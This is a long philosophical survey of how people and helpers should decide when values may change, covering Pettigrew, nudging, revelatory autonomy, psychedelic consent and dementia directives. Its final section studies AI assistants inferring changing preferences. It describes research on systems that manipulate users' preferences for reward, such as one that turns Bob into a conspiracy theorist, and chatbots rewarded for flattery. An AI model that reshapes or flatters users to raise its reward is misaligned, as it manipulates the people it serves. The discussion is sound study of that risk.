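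Burri (2022), in *Review of Richard Pettigrew’s Choosing for Changing Selves*, objects that this reasoning favours the present self whatever its values are. In the published book, the retired Fernando wants to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Burri invents Fernanda, who now wants such portraits but knows she will prefer to give the money to charity once she retires. If she weighs her selves by closeness of values, she should bind herself to buying the portraits. Burri thinks it at least reasonable to give her later values more weight because they are morally better. Pettigrew could add moral quality to his list of considerations, but the list could then grow long, and Fernanda would still have to decide how much each item matters.

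The formula can therefore fit almost any decision Aneri reaches. Burri concludes that it is more useful for checking a decision than for making one. For example, if she is inclined to join the police on the first set of figures, she can check whether she is willing to give her present self a weight of less than a fifth, as that decision requires.

The weights also make Pettigrew's view closer to Isaacs's than it first seems. If Aneri sets them largely by how connected she now feels to her later self, then her later self counts because her present self cares about it, as on Isaacs's view. The two still disagree about someone who doesn't care about their later self. Pettigrew thinks the present self has something like a moral duty to give its successors some weight, so a man who despises old people can't ignore the old man he will become.

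### Whether later selves are like other people

Pettigrew explains this duty by imagining a group of people, perhaps held by a kidnapper, in which only one person at a time can make decisions. Whoever's turn it is should consider what the others want. He thinks a person's selves are in a similar position, because the power to decide passes from one to the next.

A natural objection is that Aneri's later self isn't a third party. Aneri will live that life, and she might feel alienated from a decision in which her view was only one among many. L. A. Paul complained that people who choose by other parents' ratings leave out their own perspective, and someone could make the same complaint here. Pettigrew uses alienation as an argument against *requiring* equal weights. He also points out that Hume and, on some readings, early Buddhism denied that a person is a single unchanging self, and that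 people whose values have changed often say they used to be someone else.

The comparison with hostages is also weak because the other hostages exist whatever the one in charge decides, while the police officer who loves her job will exist only if Aneri joins. If Aneri goes into conservation, she hasn't let that officer down. She may have a good reason to want a life she would value at 8, but it is hard to see how she could owe it to the officer who would value it. A duty to one's later selves makes more sense for Fernando, who will retire with his new values whatever he signs today and will then have to do without money he wants.

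### When a fuller description changes the answer

Averaging can also give different answers depending on how much detail the options include. Pettigrew takes this problem from Matthias Hild and illustrates it with Maura and Noni, who could stay in, which both value at 0, or see a film called *Washington*. It might be a biography of the president or a drama about the city. Maura values the biography at 3 and the drama at −5, and Noni values them the other way round. Each is 75% sure that the film is the kind they like, so each values going out at 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 5 = 1, and on average going out is better than staying in. But their average utility is −1 for the biography and −1 for the drama, so on average staying in is better whichever film it is.

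The same thing can happen within one person. Pettigrew describes a prospective parent who, at every stage, will assign a value of 2 to being Sophie's parent and 1 to not adopting. Once the description includes whether Sophie is an introvert or an extrovert, and how the parent's feelings about each will develop, the average value of adopting falls from 2 to 0, making it the worse choice.

He replies that people should use a description detailed enough to include everything any of their selves will ever care about. More detail would then make no difference to any self's utilities, so the answer would not change. In principle, that seems the right level of detail. But, as with the neighbour's ewe, people can't list in advance things they have never thought to care about.

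### Putting different selves on one scale

None of these sums makes sense unless the 3 and the 8 measure the same thing. Economists have long had trouble comparing one person's utilities with another's, and in 2015 Briggs pointed out that the same problem arises between the selves of one person. If nobody can solve it, Aneri has two conflicting rankings and no way to tell which difference is larger.

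The usual way of measuring utilities, due to Frank Ramsey and to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, relies on gambles. Suppose someone assigns 10 to the best outcome and 0 to the worst. If they are indifferent between getting a third outcome for certain and taking a gamble with a 75% chance of the best and a 25% chance of the worst, the third outcome has a utility of 7.5. The numbers at the two ends are arbitrary, so averaging two selves' utilities without fixing a common scale would be like averaging a Celsius temperature with a Fahrenheit one.

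One proposal is to give every self's scale of value the same top and bottom. Pettigrew objects with the case of Michael, who keeps imagining more horrible tortures. Each one becomes his new worst outcome and raises the value of everything above it, so a lemon ice cream becomes worth more to him just because he has imagined a worse torture. John Harsanyi proposed having one person imagine being each of the others and rank the results. Aneri would then have to imagine accurately being her later self, and Paul argues that people often can't do this.

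Finding two things that haven't changed in value is harder than it might seem. The later Aneri could say that she likes chocolate and vanilla ice cream exactly as much as before, and that they add as much to her life as they used to. But she now eats them as a police officer, and she values that life more than she did before.

Pettigrew therefore has people compare differences in value. Suppose that before joining, Aneri valued a clerical job at 2, police work at 3 and conservation work at 7. Afterwards she might judge that the value of police work has risen by as much as the earlier gap between conservation work and the clerical job. That gap was 5, so police work is now worth 8. A second judgement of this kind, about some other outcome, fixes the rest of the scale.

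This method requires the later Aneri to remember what the old gaps felt like, which may be hard if her sensibility has changed. The present Aneri has to estimate the figures before she chooses, using what police officers tell her. A small error could change which choice is better. If the right figure were 7 instead of 8, no positive weight on her later self would make the police the better choice. If it were 9, she should join as long as her present self had less than a third of the weight.

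### When the risk is part of what a person values

Randell thinks that measuring utilities by gambles also leaves out risk, which is part of what makes some transformative experiences worth having. Philip Ebert and Simon Robertson argue that danger is part of the value of mountaineering. Climbers don't want to fall, but an ascent on which nobody could fall would be a different and lesser achievement. The usual way to measure what reaching the summit of Everest is worth to a climber is to have them compare a gamble with reaching the summit *for certain*. Randell thinks this measures the wrong experience, because the certainty removes the risk.

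Randell extends the point to less dangerous choices. New teachers risk becoming as jaded as some of their colleagues. Nobody wants that to happen, but teachers who stay committed to their students can be proud of that partly because they might have become jaded. If so, Pettigrew's formula would use the wrong utility for becoming a teacher, and weighting the selves carefully wouldn't correct the error.

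The obvious reply is to include the danger in the description, so that the climber values having reached the summit after a climb that could have killed them. Randell answers that this description still guarantees that the climber survives, and that it puts risk into the outcome, although chances are supposed to be valuable in the theory only for what they might bring. The second objection is a real problem for anyone who wants to keep that part of the theory. The first seems less damaging, because a climber who is safely home knows for certain that they survived and can still say how much it means to them to have done something so dangerous.

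A prospective teacher might instead rely on ratings from existing teachers, who presumably considered the risk when rating the job. Randell thinks this leaves the problem unsolved, since those teachers would need some other way to assign numbers to their experience. Relying on their ratings might also leave the newcomer unprepared for how the job could change them. Lara Buchak's alternative to expected utility theory gives risk a larger role, but Randell doubts that it helps, because it too measures the value of an outcome separately from the risk involved in reaching it.

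How much this matters depends on the choice. Randell allows that some risks only make an experience worse, such as the dangers a parent can't protect a child from, and that marrying a partner of many years may involve little risk. Joan could return to the city at the end of her year, so her move was much less risky than climbing Everest. But if part of the appeal was not knowing who she would be by then, a value assigned to village life as if she already knew would have been too low.

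## Acting for someone whose values may change

Joan's brother has to make a decision about a flat on behalf of Joan, whose values may have changed. Governments, friends, doctors and relatives often make decisions like his, though they differ in how much they control. An official may decide only which option comes first on a form, while a daughter may have to decide whether her father, who no longer recognises her, gets antibiotics. Helpers can often supply information that someone lacks, but it is harder to know what to do when the person would want different things before and after a change.

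### Steering a choice

A nudge changes how options are presented without removing any of them or making one much harder to pick. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein popularised the idea in 2008. Pettigrew (2023), in *Nudging for changing selves*, gives the example of a library cafeteria that lists its healthier dishes first, because people tend to pick what they see first. Many customers want a long and healthy life but are tempted by less healthy food in the queue, so the menu helps them get what they already want.

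Thaler and Sunstein hold that a nudge is legitimate if the people it influences would judge themselves better off for it. As Pettigrew explains it, the official imagines asking them afterwards, when they have all the relevant evidence, plenty of time and no biases. The official should imagine asking whether they are glad of the nudge as well as the choice. A customer who prefers to make their own mistakes could be glad they had the salad and still resent that the menu was designed to steer them towards it.

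This "as judged by themselves" test faces a problem when the nudge changes the values people use to judge it. In a 2019 draft that Pettigrew discusses, L. A. Paul and Sunstein raised this problem for nudges towards transformative choices. Suppose a government nudges a contentedly childless person into adopting. They come to love the child, so they are glad of the nudge, and it passes the test. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) adds subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to the story, and the nudge still passes.

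Paul and Sunstein (2025) say in *As Judged by Themselves* that the test is indeterminate for such choices, because people might be happy whichever way they chose. A government could then nudge people in either direction and expect their approval. They think some measure of welfare might show which direction is better, but they see serious questions about whether the two lives are comparable.

One repair is to ask people both before and after the nudge. That rules out nudging the contentedly childless person, who would object beforehand. Pettigrew argues that asking at both times isn't enough. He compares this person, whom he calls Happy Parent, with another he calls Unhappy Parent. Both would keep their present values if they didn't adopt a child.

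| | Utility of child-free life | Utility of life as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Happy Parent, before | 12 | 8 |
| Happy Parent, after adopting | 4 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, before | 120 | 128 |
| Unhappy Parent, after adopting | 8 | 12 |

Unhappy Parent wants to adopt beforehand and is glad of it afterwards, so a nudge to adopt is acceptable by their preferences at both times. But it would leave them with a life they value at 12, when they could have had one they valued at 120.

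Pettigrew's replacement test therefore uses the weighted average of a person's selves that he recommends for choosing on one's own behalf. An official would apply it like this:

1. Estimate how much the person values each life now, and how much they would value it later if they were living it.
2. For each life, average those two figures, using the weights the person now gives to their present and later selves.
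3. Average them again, using the weights the person would give after the nudge.
4. Allow the nudge only if the option it favours comes out ahead both times.

Suppose both people now give their present self three-quarters of the weight. For Happy Parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 128 = 38, and staying child-free scores 12. Adopting does even better if the later self gives itself more weight than the earlier one, so the test allows the nudge. For Unhappy Parent, adopting scores 0.75 × 128 + 0.25 × 12 = 99, and staying child-free scores 120, so the test forbids the nudge.

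Pettigrew introduced Happy Parent as someone the government should *not* nudge, yet on these figures the nudge passes his own test. He could reply that Happy Parent would choose to adopt after giving their later self its due weight, so the nudge only corrects a mistake. But this result depends heavily on Happy Parent coming to value parenthood at 128. If the value were 20, adopting would score only 11 and the nudge would fail the test, so an official who can't tell which value is right for someone shouldn't nudge them towards parenthood.

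The official also has to know the weights. Pettigrew thinks this is possible, because what people say and choose reveals something about their weights. Someone who says they don't recognise themselves in the parent they would become probably gives that future self little weight. Governments already need this sort of knowledge for ordinary nudges. Whether they may nudge someone to raise their pension contributions from £140 to £200 a month depends partly on how much that person cares about their retired self.

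Many people have never set any weights. Suppose Happy Parent hasn't, but would favour staying child-free if they thought about it, and the government nudges them into adopting anyway. On a common view, people are autonomous if they would endorse their values on reflection. The new parent does endorse their values, so on this view the nudge doesn't violate their autonomy. Pettigrew concludes that the nudge is still wrong, because governments shouldn't have the power to shape what citizens care about. He compares it to party political propaganda in schools. He does think a government may nudge people towards what they *would* want if they considered the question, provided that it has strong evidence of what that is.

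In his 2021 essay, Pettigrew explains why autonomy is an unreliable guide here. If people are autonomous whenever they endorse the values they have at the time, a contented addict counts as autonomous. If an earlier self must endorse those values too, many new parents don't count. Pettigrew also asks whether autonomy belongs to the whole person or to each self. Someone who installs an app that cuts off social media after five minutes removes an option that their later self would have chosen. This looks like both a person running their own life and one self restricting another. Pettigrew says he offers no solutions.

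Joan used her brother rather like that app when she told him to keep the flat whatever she said later. Pettigrew notes that people are more willing to side with the earlier self when the change is a passing temptation. Her brother could reasonably have ignored a letter she wrote in her first homesick week, or after one perfect afternoon in June, but a preference that has lasted through a winter is harder to treat as a temptation.

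If people choose badly because they are ignorant or biased, an official can nudge them with a warning, a reminder or a better set of options. If the nudge would change their values, the official needs good evidence of how they weigh their selves at different times, and otherwise should not nudge them.

### Trying to stop someone

Friends and relatives can usually influence a choice more directly, by arguing. Akhlaghi (2022), in *Transformative experience and the right to revelatory autonomy*, asks when anyone may try to prevent another person from making a transformative choice. In one of his examples, Siavash is thinking of leaving a well-paid job in the city to become a schoolteacher, and his best friend Shireen wonders whether to try to stop him. Akhlaghi counts rational persuasion as interference, along with force, manipulation and coercion.

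Akhlaghi argues that Shireen can't justify interfering on the grounds that teaching would change Siavash for the worse, that stopping him would be in his best interests, or that teaching has a lower expected utility for him than his present job. She can't know enough to tell whether any of these is true. She knows that he has expensive tastes and would see less of his workmates. But he might keep up the friendships and manage his money, or he might stop caring about expensive things. Even if she could foresee all this, she would still have to decide whether the interests of the present or the future Siavash should count, and Akhlaghi thinks either choice would be arbitrary.

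Akhlaghi proposes instead that people have a right to "revelatory autonomy", which is the right to decide for themselves whether to find out who they will become. Others have a matching duty not to interfere. The right belongs to the person who faces the choice now, so Shireen owes the duty to the present Siavash and doesn't have to forecast what he will want later. Akhlaghi bases the right on the value of self-making. People can't control exactly who a transformative choice will make them, but they have some part in shaping their own lives if they make the choice themselves.

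The right has limits. Others may stop someone who wants to discover what it is like to go on a killing spree, because the wrong to the victims outweighs the right. They may also stop a friend who wants to discover what it is like to cut off their own body from the waist down, because the reason to protect the friend from pointless harm outweighs it. Akhlaghi also thinks the right is stronger when a choice is more likely to change someone's core values, so it takes much less to justify interfering with someone's decision to eat their first cheeseburger than with their decision to go to university.

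Akhlaghi argues that even a good argument can violate a friend's rights, because a person can respect a friend's ability to reason and still crowd out the friend's own deliberation by arguing too early or too forcefully. A person can also argue as if they knew what the experience would be like for the friend. If Joan's brother had told her before she left, "You'll be miserable by November", he would have been claiming to know something that he didn't. Telling her when the last bus leaves would involve no such claim. According to Christ's College, Cambridge, where Akhlaghi worked, he accepts that giving factual information to someone who asks for it can be permissible, and he doesn't want people to make all such choices alone.

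Duarte d′Almeida and MacDonald (2025), in *Is There a Right to Revelatory Autonomy?*, agree that interference is justified much less often than people suppose, but deny that there is any such right. They argue that it couldn't hold for a wide range of transformative choices and would cover many choices that are unlikely to transform anyone. They also think Akhlaghi's account is no better than its rivals at handling what a helper can't know.

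The cheeseburger example supports them on that last point. To know how strong Siavash's right is, Shireen has to estimate how much teaching is likely to change him, which requires the kind of forecast about his future values that was supposed to be unnecessary. She can probably make a rough one by asking people who changed careers. But then she may also be able to predict roughly whether he would be better off, and Akhlaghi rejected the other answers on the grounds that she couldn't predict this.

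His account still gives sensible advice about what Shireen should say. She can tell Siavash what she knows about teachers' pay, since he may not have looked it up. If her real objection is that she prefers the man he is now, more facts won't help, and she should admit that this is her preference and let him choose.

People can also push someone *into* a transformative experience. In *Don't Tell Me to Change*, Silver (2026) argues that people have a right to refuse such experiences and so affirm who they already are. One of Silver's examples is Samuel, a strong seventeen-year-old student with enough credits to start university a year early. Silver thinks his parents would wrong him by forcing him to go instead of letting him finish school, even if going early would make him happier. It also seems wrong for someone who takes a job in a very different culture to expect their spouse to come too.

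Imposing such a change seems wrong even when the person is a young adult who has no plans, so Silver doesn't think the pressure is wrong merely because it disrupts existing plans. For Silver, people can have values of their own only if they have had some part in making themselves, so they have a right to stand by the result, though not an absolute one. In the film *The Terminator*, Sarah Connor learns that she will have a son whom humanity needs to survive. Silver thinks that if she had to choose, she might be morally required to have the child, but that demanding it of her would still wrong her.

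Joan's employer sent her to the village. If the employer thought the year there might change her values, then on Silver's view she has a complaint even if she is now delighted with the result, because her delight came from the change she was entitled to refuse. The complaint is weaker if she could have said no without losing her job.

### Asking for consent to treatment

Doctors must make sure that patients understand a treatment and consent to it. Psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy combines psychological support with a drug such as psilocybin or LSD, which can make people feel that the boundary between themselves and the world has dissolved. Jacobs (2023), in *Transformative experience and informed consent to psychedelic-assisted psychotherapy*, argues that this treatment makes informed consent difficult because patients who have never taken such a drug can't know what the experience will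 be like, and because the treatment may change the values on which they based their decision.

Jacobs considers changed values a more serious problem than new experiences. Many ordinary treatments involve a new experience, as a first bone marrow donation does. Lasting changes in outlook are less common in medicine, and the evidence that psychedelics cause them is still preliminary. In one pooled analysis of psilocybin studies, 18% of participants reported positive changes in their values and 5% reported negative ones. For relationships with other people, 25% reported positive changes and 7% reported negative ones.

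In a trial of psilocybin for giving up smoking, participants smoked an average of 18 cigarettes a day and had tried to quit seven times. Many of those who succeeded later described quitting as one of the least important effects of taking part. Jacobs points out that recovery from an illness wouldn't explain all such changes, such as why a patient in a depression study became a vegetarian and remained one.

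Smith and Sisti think patients can consent if doctors tell them more. On the BMJ's medical ethics blog, they call for "enhanced consent", in which doctors pay more attention to such effects than they do when prescribing other psychiatric drugs. As Jacobs describes the proposal, doctors would warn patients that they might feel they had lost themselves, or might become more spiritual even if they weren't before. Smith and Appelbaum suggest letting patients talk to people who have had the treatment.

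Jacobs welcomes both ideas but thinks they serve only one of the two purposes of informed consent. The first purpose is to authorise the doctor to do something that would otherwise violate the patient's rights, and Jacobs thinks that a patient who has gone through the enhanced process understands enough for that. The second is to help patients choose the treatment that best fits their values. Jacobs thinks this is impossible here, because patients can't assess an experience they can't imagine, and they can't foresee what they will care about afterwards.

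Smith and Sisti argued in 2021 that people can consent to marriages, new jobs and moves to new places without being able to imagine them fully. Jacobs answers that consent to medical treatment requires more understanding than consent to marriage, because doctors, unlike spouses, have a professional duty of care and know far more than the patient. Smith and Sisti also point to ordinary psychotherapy, which can change people deeply without anyone doubting their consent. Villiger notes that psychotherapy usually works more slowly than psilocybin, and that this may matter. Patients who dislike how they are changing after six sessions of psychotherapy can stop going, but they can't stop a psilocybin trip halfway through.

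Jacobs's argument shows that patients can't be certain the treatment fits their values, but they may still be able to judge whether it does. They can use the 18% and the 5% as information about how values change. A smoker who wants above all to be alive for her granddaughter's wedding can ask whether former patients still cared about their families. Trial participants who quit smoking also got what they had signed up for, even if it later seemed less important to them. Consent would look more doubtful if someone came out of the treatment still smoking and no longer minding. A patient with severe depression may know enough about the alternative to treatment to take the risk, as in Villiger's argument about gender transition.

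Refusing to offer transformative treatments wouldn't avoid the problem either. Jacobs gives the example of parents who must choose between their child's death and life with a permanently disabled child. Any decision they make, including doing nothing, is likely to change them.

A more recent paper, Caporuscio's *Transient or transformative?* (2026), questions whether the drug changes people's values so suddenly. It argues that the psychedelic experience usually only begins the change, and that patients have to work through it afterwards, sober and by their own choices, to make it last. In a blog post about the paper, *The trip is not the transformation* (2026), Caporuscio describes this as a long series of small decisions. On this account, the person who makes those decisions is continuous enough with the person who signed the consent form for the consent to be meaningful.

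Joan was sober all year, but sober decisions can still rest on altered values. If a single session changes what seems important to a patient, the decisions that follow may only reflect that change. If the change takes weeks, as it may on Caporuscio's account, a therapist can ask several times whether the patient wants to go on with it, and can look back with them at what they hoped for when they signed. Doctors can reduce patients' ignorance beforehand with warnings, figures and conversations with former patients. This doesn't remove the risk of changed values, but doctors can also ask patients in advance which changes they would hate, and avoid pressing them towards new beliefs while they are still making sense of the experience.

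### Deciding for someone with dementia

An advance directive is a document in which people say how they want doctors to treat them if they can no longer decide. Someone might write that they don't want antibiotics if they develop dementia and then catch pneumonia. Years later they have both, and they seem to be enjoying life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they aren't legally competent to change the directive, so somebody else has to decide whether to follow it.

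The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin defended the earlier self's wishes in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as one of the happiest people he knew. She enjoyed peanut butter and jelly sandwiches and mystery novels, though her place in the novels jumped from day to day. Dworkin supposed that, before her illness, she had signed a directive refusing treatment for any other life-threatening disease.

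Dworkin distinguished people's *experiential* interests, such as enjoying a sandwich, from their *critical* interests, which concern what they think makes a life good as a whole. Margo can no longer form a view about her life as a whole. Dworkin argued that she still has an interest in her life going the way she thought it should, so others should respect the directive even though she is happy.

Dworkin saw that whether to follow an advance directive depends on why people's choices deserve respect. If the reason is that people are the best judges of their own interests, a directive about dementia has a weak claim to be followed, since its author had never had dementia when writing it. Dworkin thought the better reason is that choosing lets people live by their own character and convictions, which Margo could do before her dementia but no longer can.

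The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied to Dworkin in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), defending the present patient's interests. She doubted that most people care as much about the overall shape of their lives as Dworkin supposed. People may also sign directives knowing little about dementia, and expect it to feel worse than it does for someone like Margo. Competent people can change their minds when they discover such a mistake, but Margo can't, so a strict rule of following directives would hold her to it. Dresser thought decisions about Margo's care should give real weight to how her life is for her now.

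The philosopher Emily Walsh (2020) connected this debate to Paul's work. She argued that dementia is a cognitively transformative experience and that the preferences it produces deserve moral weight. As Villiger summarises the argument, a directive about dementia may carry little weight because the person who wrote it didn't know what the disease would be like or how it might change their preferences.

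This is a reason to trust the earlier self less, but it doesn't show that the later self knows better. When Joan wrote to her brother, she could remember the city and understand what giving up a lease involves. Someone with advanced dementia may not remember what they used to care about or why they signed the directive, and may not understand what antibiotics do. The disease changes their preferences while taking away much of the knowledge they would need to compare life with dementia to life without it. By Mill's test, neither self is a competent judge, since the earlier one never had dementia and the later one no longer has a clear grasp of life without it.

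The later self knows what today is like, but a person with advanced dementia may be unable to use that knowledge, and other people can learn much of it. A nurse can see that a patient hums at breakfast or cries when someone washes her. This is evidence about how the patient's life is going, and it would have been useful to the person who wrote the directive. The patient's present feelings also matter in themselves. If a needle frightens her, her fear is a reason not to use it, whether or not she understands what it is for.

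How readily a directive should be set aside depends on what it was based on. Suppose a man signed a directive refusing antibiotics because he expected to be in constant distress, but his daughter now finds him content. His forecast was wrong, and she has good reason to think he would have written something else if he had known. Setting the directive aside serves the values he had when he signed it. Now suppose he wrote that he might well be content but still didn't want to live on without recognising his children. His contentment doesn't count against that directive, because he had already considered it, so his daughter has to choose between what he valued then and what he enjoys now.

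The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that she might use a weighted average of the two selves' values, as Pettigrew proposes for a person's own decisions. But in Pettigrew's account the present self sets the weights. Her father can no longer do that, so she would have to set them for him, perhaps guided by how he used to talk about old age. The encyclopedia adds that if the transformation has made him a different person, following the directive means binding him to a stranger's wishes. If he is a different person, it is also hard to explain why he is entitled to the earlier person's pension.

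People who write directives can make this easier for their families. They can spend time with people who have dementia before deciding, and revise the document as they learn more, while they are still able to. Because their values may also change, they can give their reasons, say whether their instructions should still apply if they are happy with dementia, and name someone they trust to decide when the document doesn't fit the situation. If the father has written only "no antibiotics", his daughter can't tell whether he feared suffering or feared becoming someone who wouldn't know her.

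## What an AI assistant should conclude from a choice made after the experience

Alice has a health problem, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and tells it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Some months later, she tells it to forget all that and order her a burger. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) opens with a case like this. The assistant is in the same position as Joan's brother after he received her letter about the flat.

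Many AI systems infer what people want from their choices. Their designers usually represent a person's preferences with a reward function, which, like a utility function, assigns a number to each possible outcome. The system then looks for the reward function that best explains the person's choices. Designers have to decide beforehand whether that function can change over time, and their decision largely determines what the system will conclude when Alice asks for the burger.

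### One fixed reward

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies a person whose reward function never changes but who has to discover it. It adapts a standard problem in which a player looks for the best arm on a slot machine by trying several. Each arm pays out at random around its own fixed average. In the assistive version, the person asks for an arm, and a robot pulls either that arm or another. The person sees the payout, but the robot sees only the requests and has to infer the payouts from them.

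Later requests are usually better evidence in this model, because the person has seen more rewards by then. A robot that assumes the person already knows what they like can miss this. It might pull the arm they have requested most often, which works well if their mistakes are random, but Chan and colleagues proved that this rule can fail permanently when the person is still learning. Suppose one arm is familiar and the other is unfamiliar but better, and the person always asks for whichever has done better so far. If the unfamiliar arm gives poor rewards the first few times, the person goes back to the familiar one, the robot copies them, and neither tries the better arm again. Similarly, Alice could stop eating lentils permanently if she had one bad stew and her assistant kept reordering her usual meal.

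In experiments, a robot that allowed for the person's learning first tried options on their behalf, so that they could find out what each was like. It then let them choose for a while, and after that it stuck with the option they seemed to like best.

Even with a fixed reward, a person's latest request can be a poor guide to which arm is best. Suppose each pull of an arm wins or loses, and the person repeats an arm after a win and switches at random after a loss. They will do badly alone, because they leave the best arm every time it loses. But a robot that knows their habit can infer from each request whether the last pull won. Chan and colleagues proved that the pair can then do as well as the best possible player who sees every payout. To do so, the robot has to use the whole history of requests and overrule many of them.

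This model can't represent a change of values, because each arm's average stays fixed. When someone starts asking for a different arm, the robot can only attribute the switch to learning or error. If the person's tastes had in fact changed, the robot would keep combining evidence about the old tastes with evidence about the new ones.

### What informed preferences leave open

An assistant could aim to give people what they would ask for if they knew more or had thought harder. Suppose Alice orders the burger because she wrongly thinks her blood tests came back clear. An assistant that served her informed preferences would act on the real results. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that this approach handles learning, and think designers might extend it to reflection.

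Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that appealing to a person's informed preferences doesn't help when those preferences themselves change. People's values drift, adapt to oppressive or addictive surroundings, and sometimes change because the person set out to change them. In such cases, they say, the later preferences are no more informed or rational than the earlier ones. Alice could know all about her health both before and after the change and still want different things, as a fully informed Joan could at thirty and at sixty. An assistant that serves Alice's current preferences could succeed by changing them. Averaging over her past and future selves requires deciding how much weight to give each, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also object that it ignores the practical unity that makes someone one person.

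The claim that such changes never leave a person better informed seems too strong. One of their examples of a voluntary change is practising an art to appreciate it better, which Callard would call learning. But this doesn't make the approach work in Alice's case, since she may have gained no new appreciation of anything.

### Rewards that change

Carroll and colleagues built a model in which a person's reward function can change and the AI can help change it. Each step has a state of the world and a "cognitive state" of the person, which includes anything that affects how they evaluate things. The AI's action can alter both. Each cognitive state θ has its own reward function R_θ, which can score any step, including steps the person goes through in a different cognitive state. People can therefore have a view now about how the AI should treat them after they have changed. If no course of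 action is best by every reward function the person might come to have, somebody has to choose which of those functions count.

Their example is Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. At each step the AI can show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to normal. The original Bob scores a step with conspiracy theories at −100 and a step without them at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores them at 100 and −100. Over three steps, the totals are:

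| Whose preferences score each step | Conspiracy theories every time | Nothing every time |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 30 |
| Bob's at that moment | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 30 |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 30 |

A system that serves Bob's current preferences at each step will convert him, because by the third step his later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection. More generally, Carroll and colleagues proved that if a one-way change would raise the average reward a person reports from then on, a system that maximises current rewards and plans far enough ahead will bring it about. Serving Bob's final preferences is worse, because his objection is ignored and converting him is worthwhile after only one step.

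Following Bob's initial preferences gives the right answer here, but only because he started out sensible. If he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, the system would have kept him one, and if he had recovered, it would have turned him back into one. Following initial preferences can also make a person miserable. In a case adapted from Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. An assistant that serves this ambition will encourage him to become a poet and to remain one even after he comes to hate it.

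These three options roughly match systems people already use. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come closest to serving current preferences. Chatbot developers often train their models on people's ratings of finished answers. This is closer to serving final preferences, and it rewards a model for winning the rater over, for instance by flattery.

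Carroll and colleagues also propose a rule that takes every self into account. The AI may take a course of action only if every self the person could become would rate it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among the courses of action that pass, it picks one that no alternative could improve on for one self without being worse for another. With Bob, only leaving him alone passes, which is the right result. But the rule will often prevent an assistant from doing anything, because an objection from a single possible self is enough to rule out an action.

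Pettigrew's weighted average is less strict. If the original Bob gets weight α and the conspiracy theorist gets the rest, showing him conspiracy theories throughout scores −300α + 300(1 − α), and leaving him alone scores 30. Converting him therefore scores higher if the original Bob gets less than 45% of the weight. Pettigrew could reduce the conspiracy theorist's weight because his values are so different from the original Bob's, but someone would have to make that judgement for Bob before the system could use it.

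The paper lists four other objectives. A system that looks only one step ahead would leave Bob alone, but it would also serve people clickbait, which they enjoy at the time but which makes them lose trust in the service. A system could follow the preferences people would have developed without it, but then it would not help them improve on those preferences. A ban on changing people's preferences at all would rule out most of what a good tutor or therapist does. Designers could also pick one set of preferences as the correct one, but they would need to know which one that is.

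No formula of this kind can be right every time, as Carroll and colleagues show with another example. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on the couch. An AI personal trainer can push her to work out, but she doesn't want it to. Once she has energy, she wants the trainer to push her even when she is tired and objects. Her numbers are the same as Bob's, so any rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would let the trainer push Diana but not let anyone convert Bob.

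The difference seems to be how each change comes about. Bob presumably ends up with false beliefs. Diana doesn't, and she may have signed up for a trainer because she knew she would need pushing. Carroll and colleagues accept that a complete enough description would include facts like these, but think one would be very hard to write.

Carroll and colleagues' model also blurs the distinction between learning and a change of values. It groups beliefs, moods and preferences into a single "cognitive state" because current methods of learning rewards don't separate them. A system using these methods could record Alice's discovery that she likes lentils and her loss of interest in her health as the same kind of change. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to call a change of belief a change of reward, but they point out that separating the two also requires value judgements. To stop a system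 from gaining by deceiving people, for example, its designers might score each step as the person would if their beliefs were correct. The designers would then have to decide which beliefs are correct.

### How often people reverse themselves anyway

Alice may have neither learned anything nor changed her values. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) measured how often people change their answers to the same moral question within a couple of weeks. Participants read about two imaginary patients and chose which should get the only available kidney. The patients could differ in eight ways, including years on the waiting list, number of dependent children and past violent crimes. Each session contained 60 choices. Six pairs came up twice in every session, with the details reordered so that people wouldn't recognise them. The analysis covers 404 people who passed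 the attention checks and completed at least three of the five sessions.

On average, people departed from their usual answer to a repeated pair between 6% and 20% of the time. They were most consistent when seven of the eight features favoured the same patient, and less consistent when the features were more divided between the two patients.

The researchers then trained AI models to predict people's choices. They compared participants whose answers and apparent reasoning both stayed steady with participants who were unsteady in both respects. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the unsteady group when each person had their own model, and 5 points higher when one language model learned from everyone. For three of the four sessions used for training, predictions for the unsteady group also got worse as time passed after training.

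Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell why any particular participant had changed. Some relied on fewer features as the sessions went on, perhaps because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them. Others continued to use many features but kept changing how much weight they gave each one. They might have been answering partly at random or still forming a view. The team concludes that a record of choices isn't enough to decide between these explanations, and that researchers should also collect people's reasons.

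The study suggests that an assistant should expect some reversals from people who haven't changed at all, though it put nobody through a transformative experience, and laypeople may choose between imaginary patients more casually than they would decide about their own lives. Suppose, with invented figures, that the assistant starts with a credence of 0.1 that Alice has really changed. She has a 90% chance of asking for a burger on a given evening if she has changed, and a 15% chance if she hasn't. One request raises the credence to 0.4, and a second on another evening raises it to 0.8, assuming the two evenings are independent, which they wouldn't be if she were having a bad week. Further requests would make a lapse a less likely explanation, but they wouldn't show whether she had learned something or come to want something else.

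### Holding people to their past values

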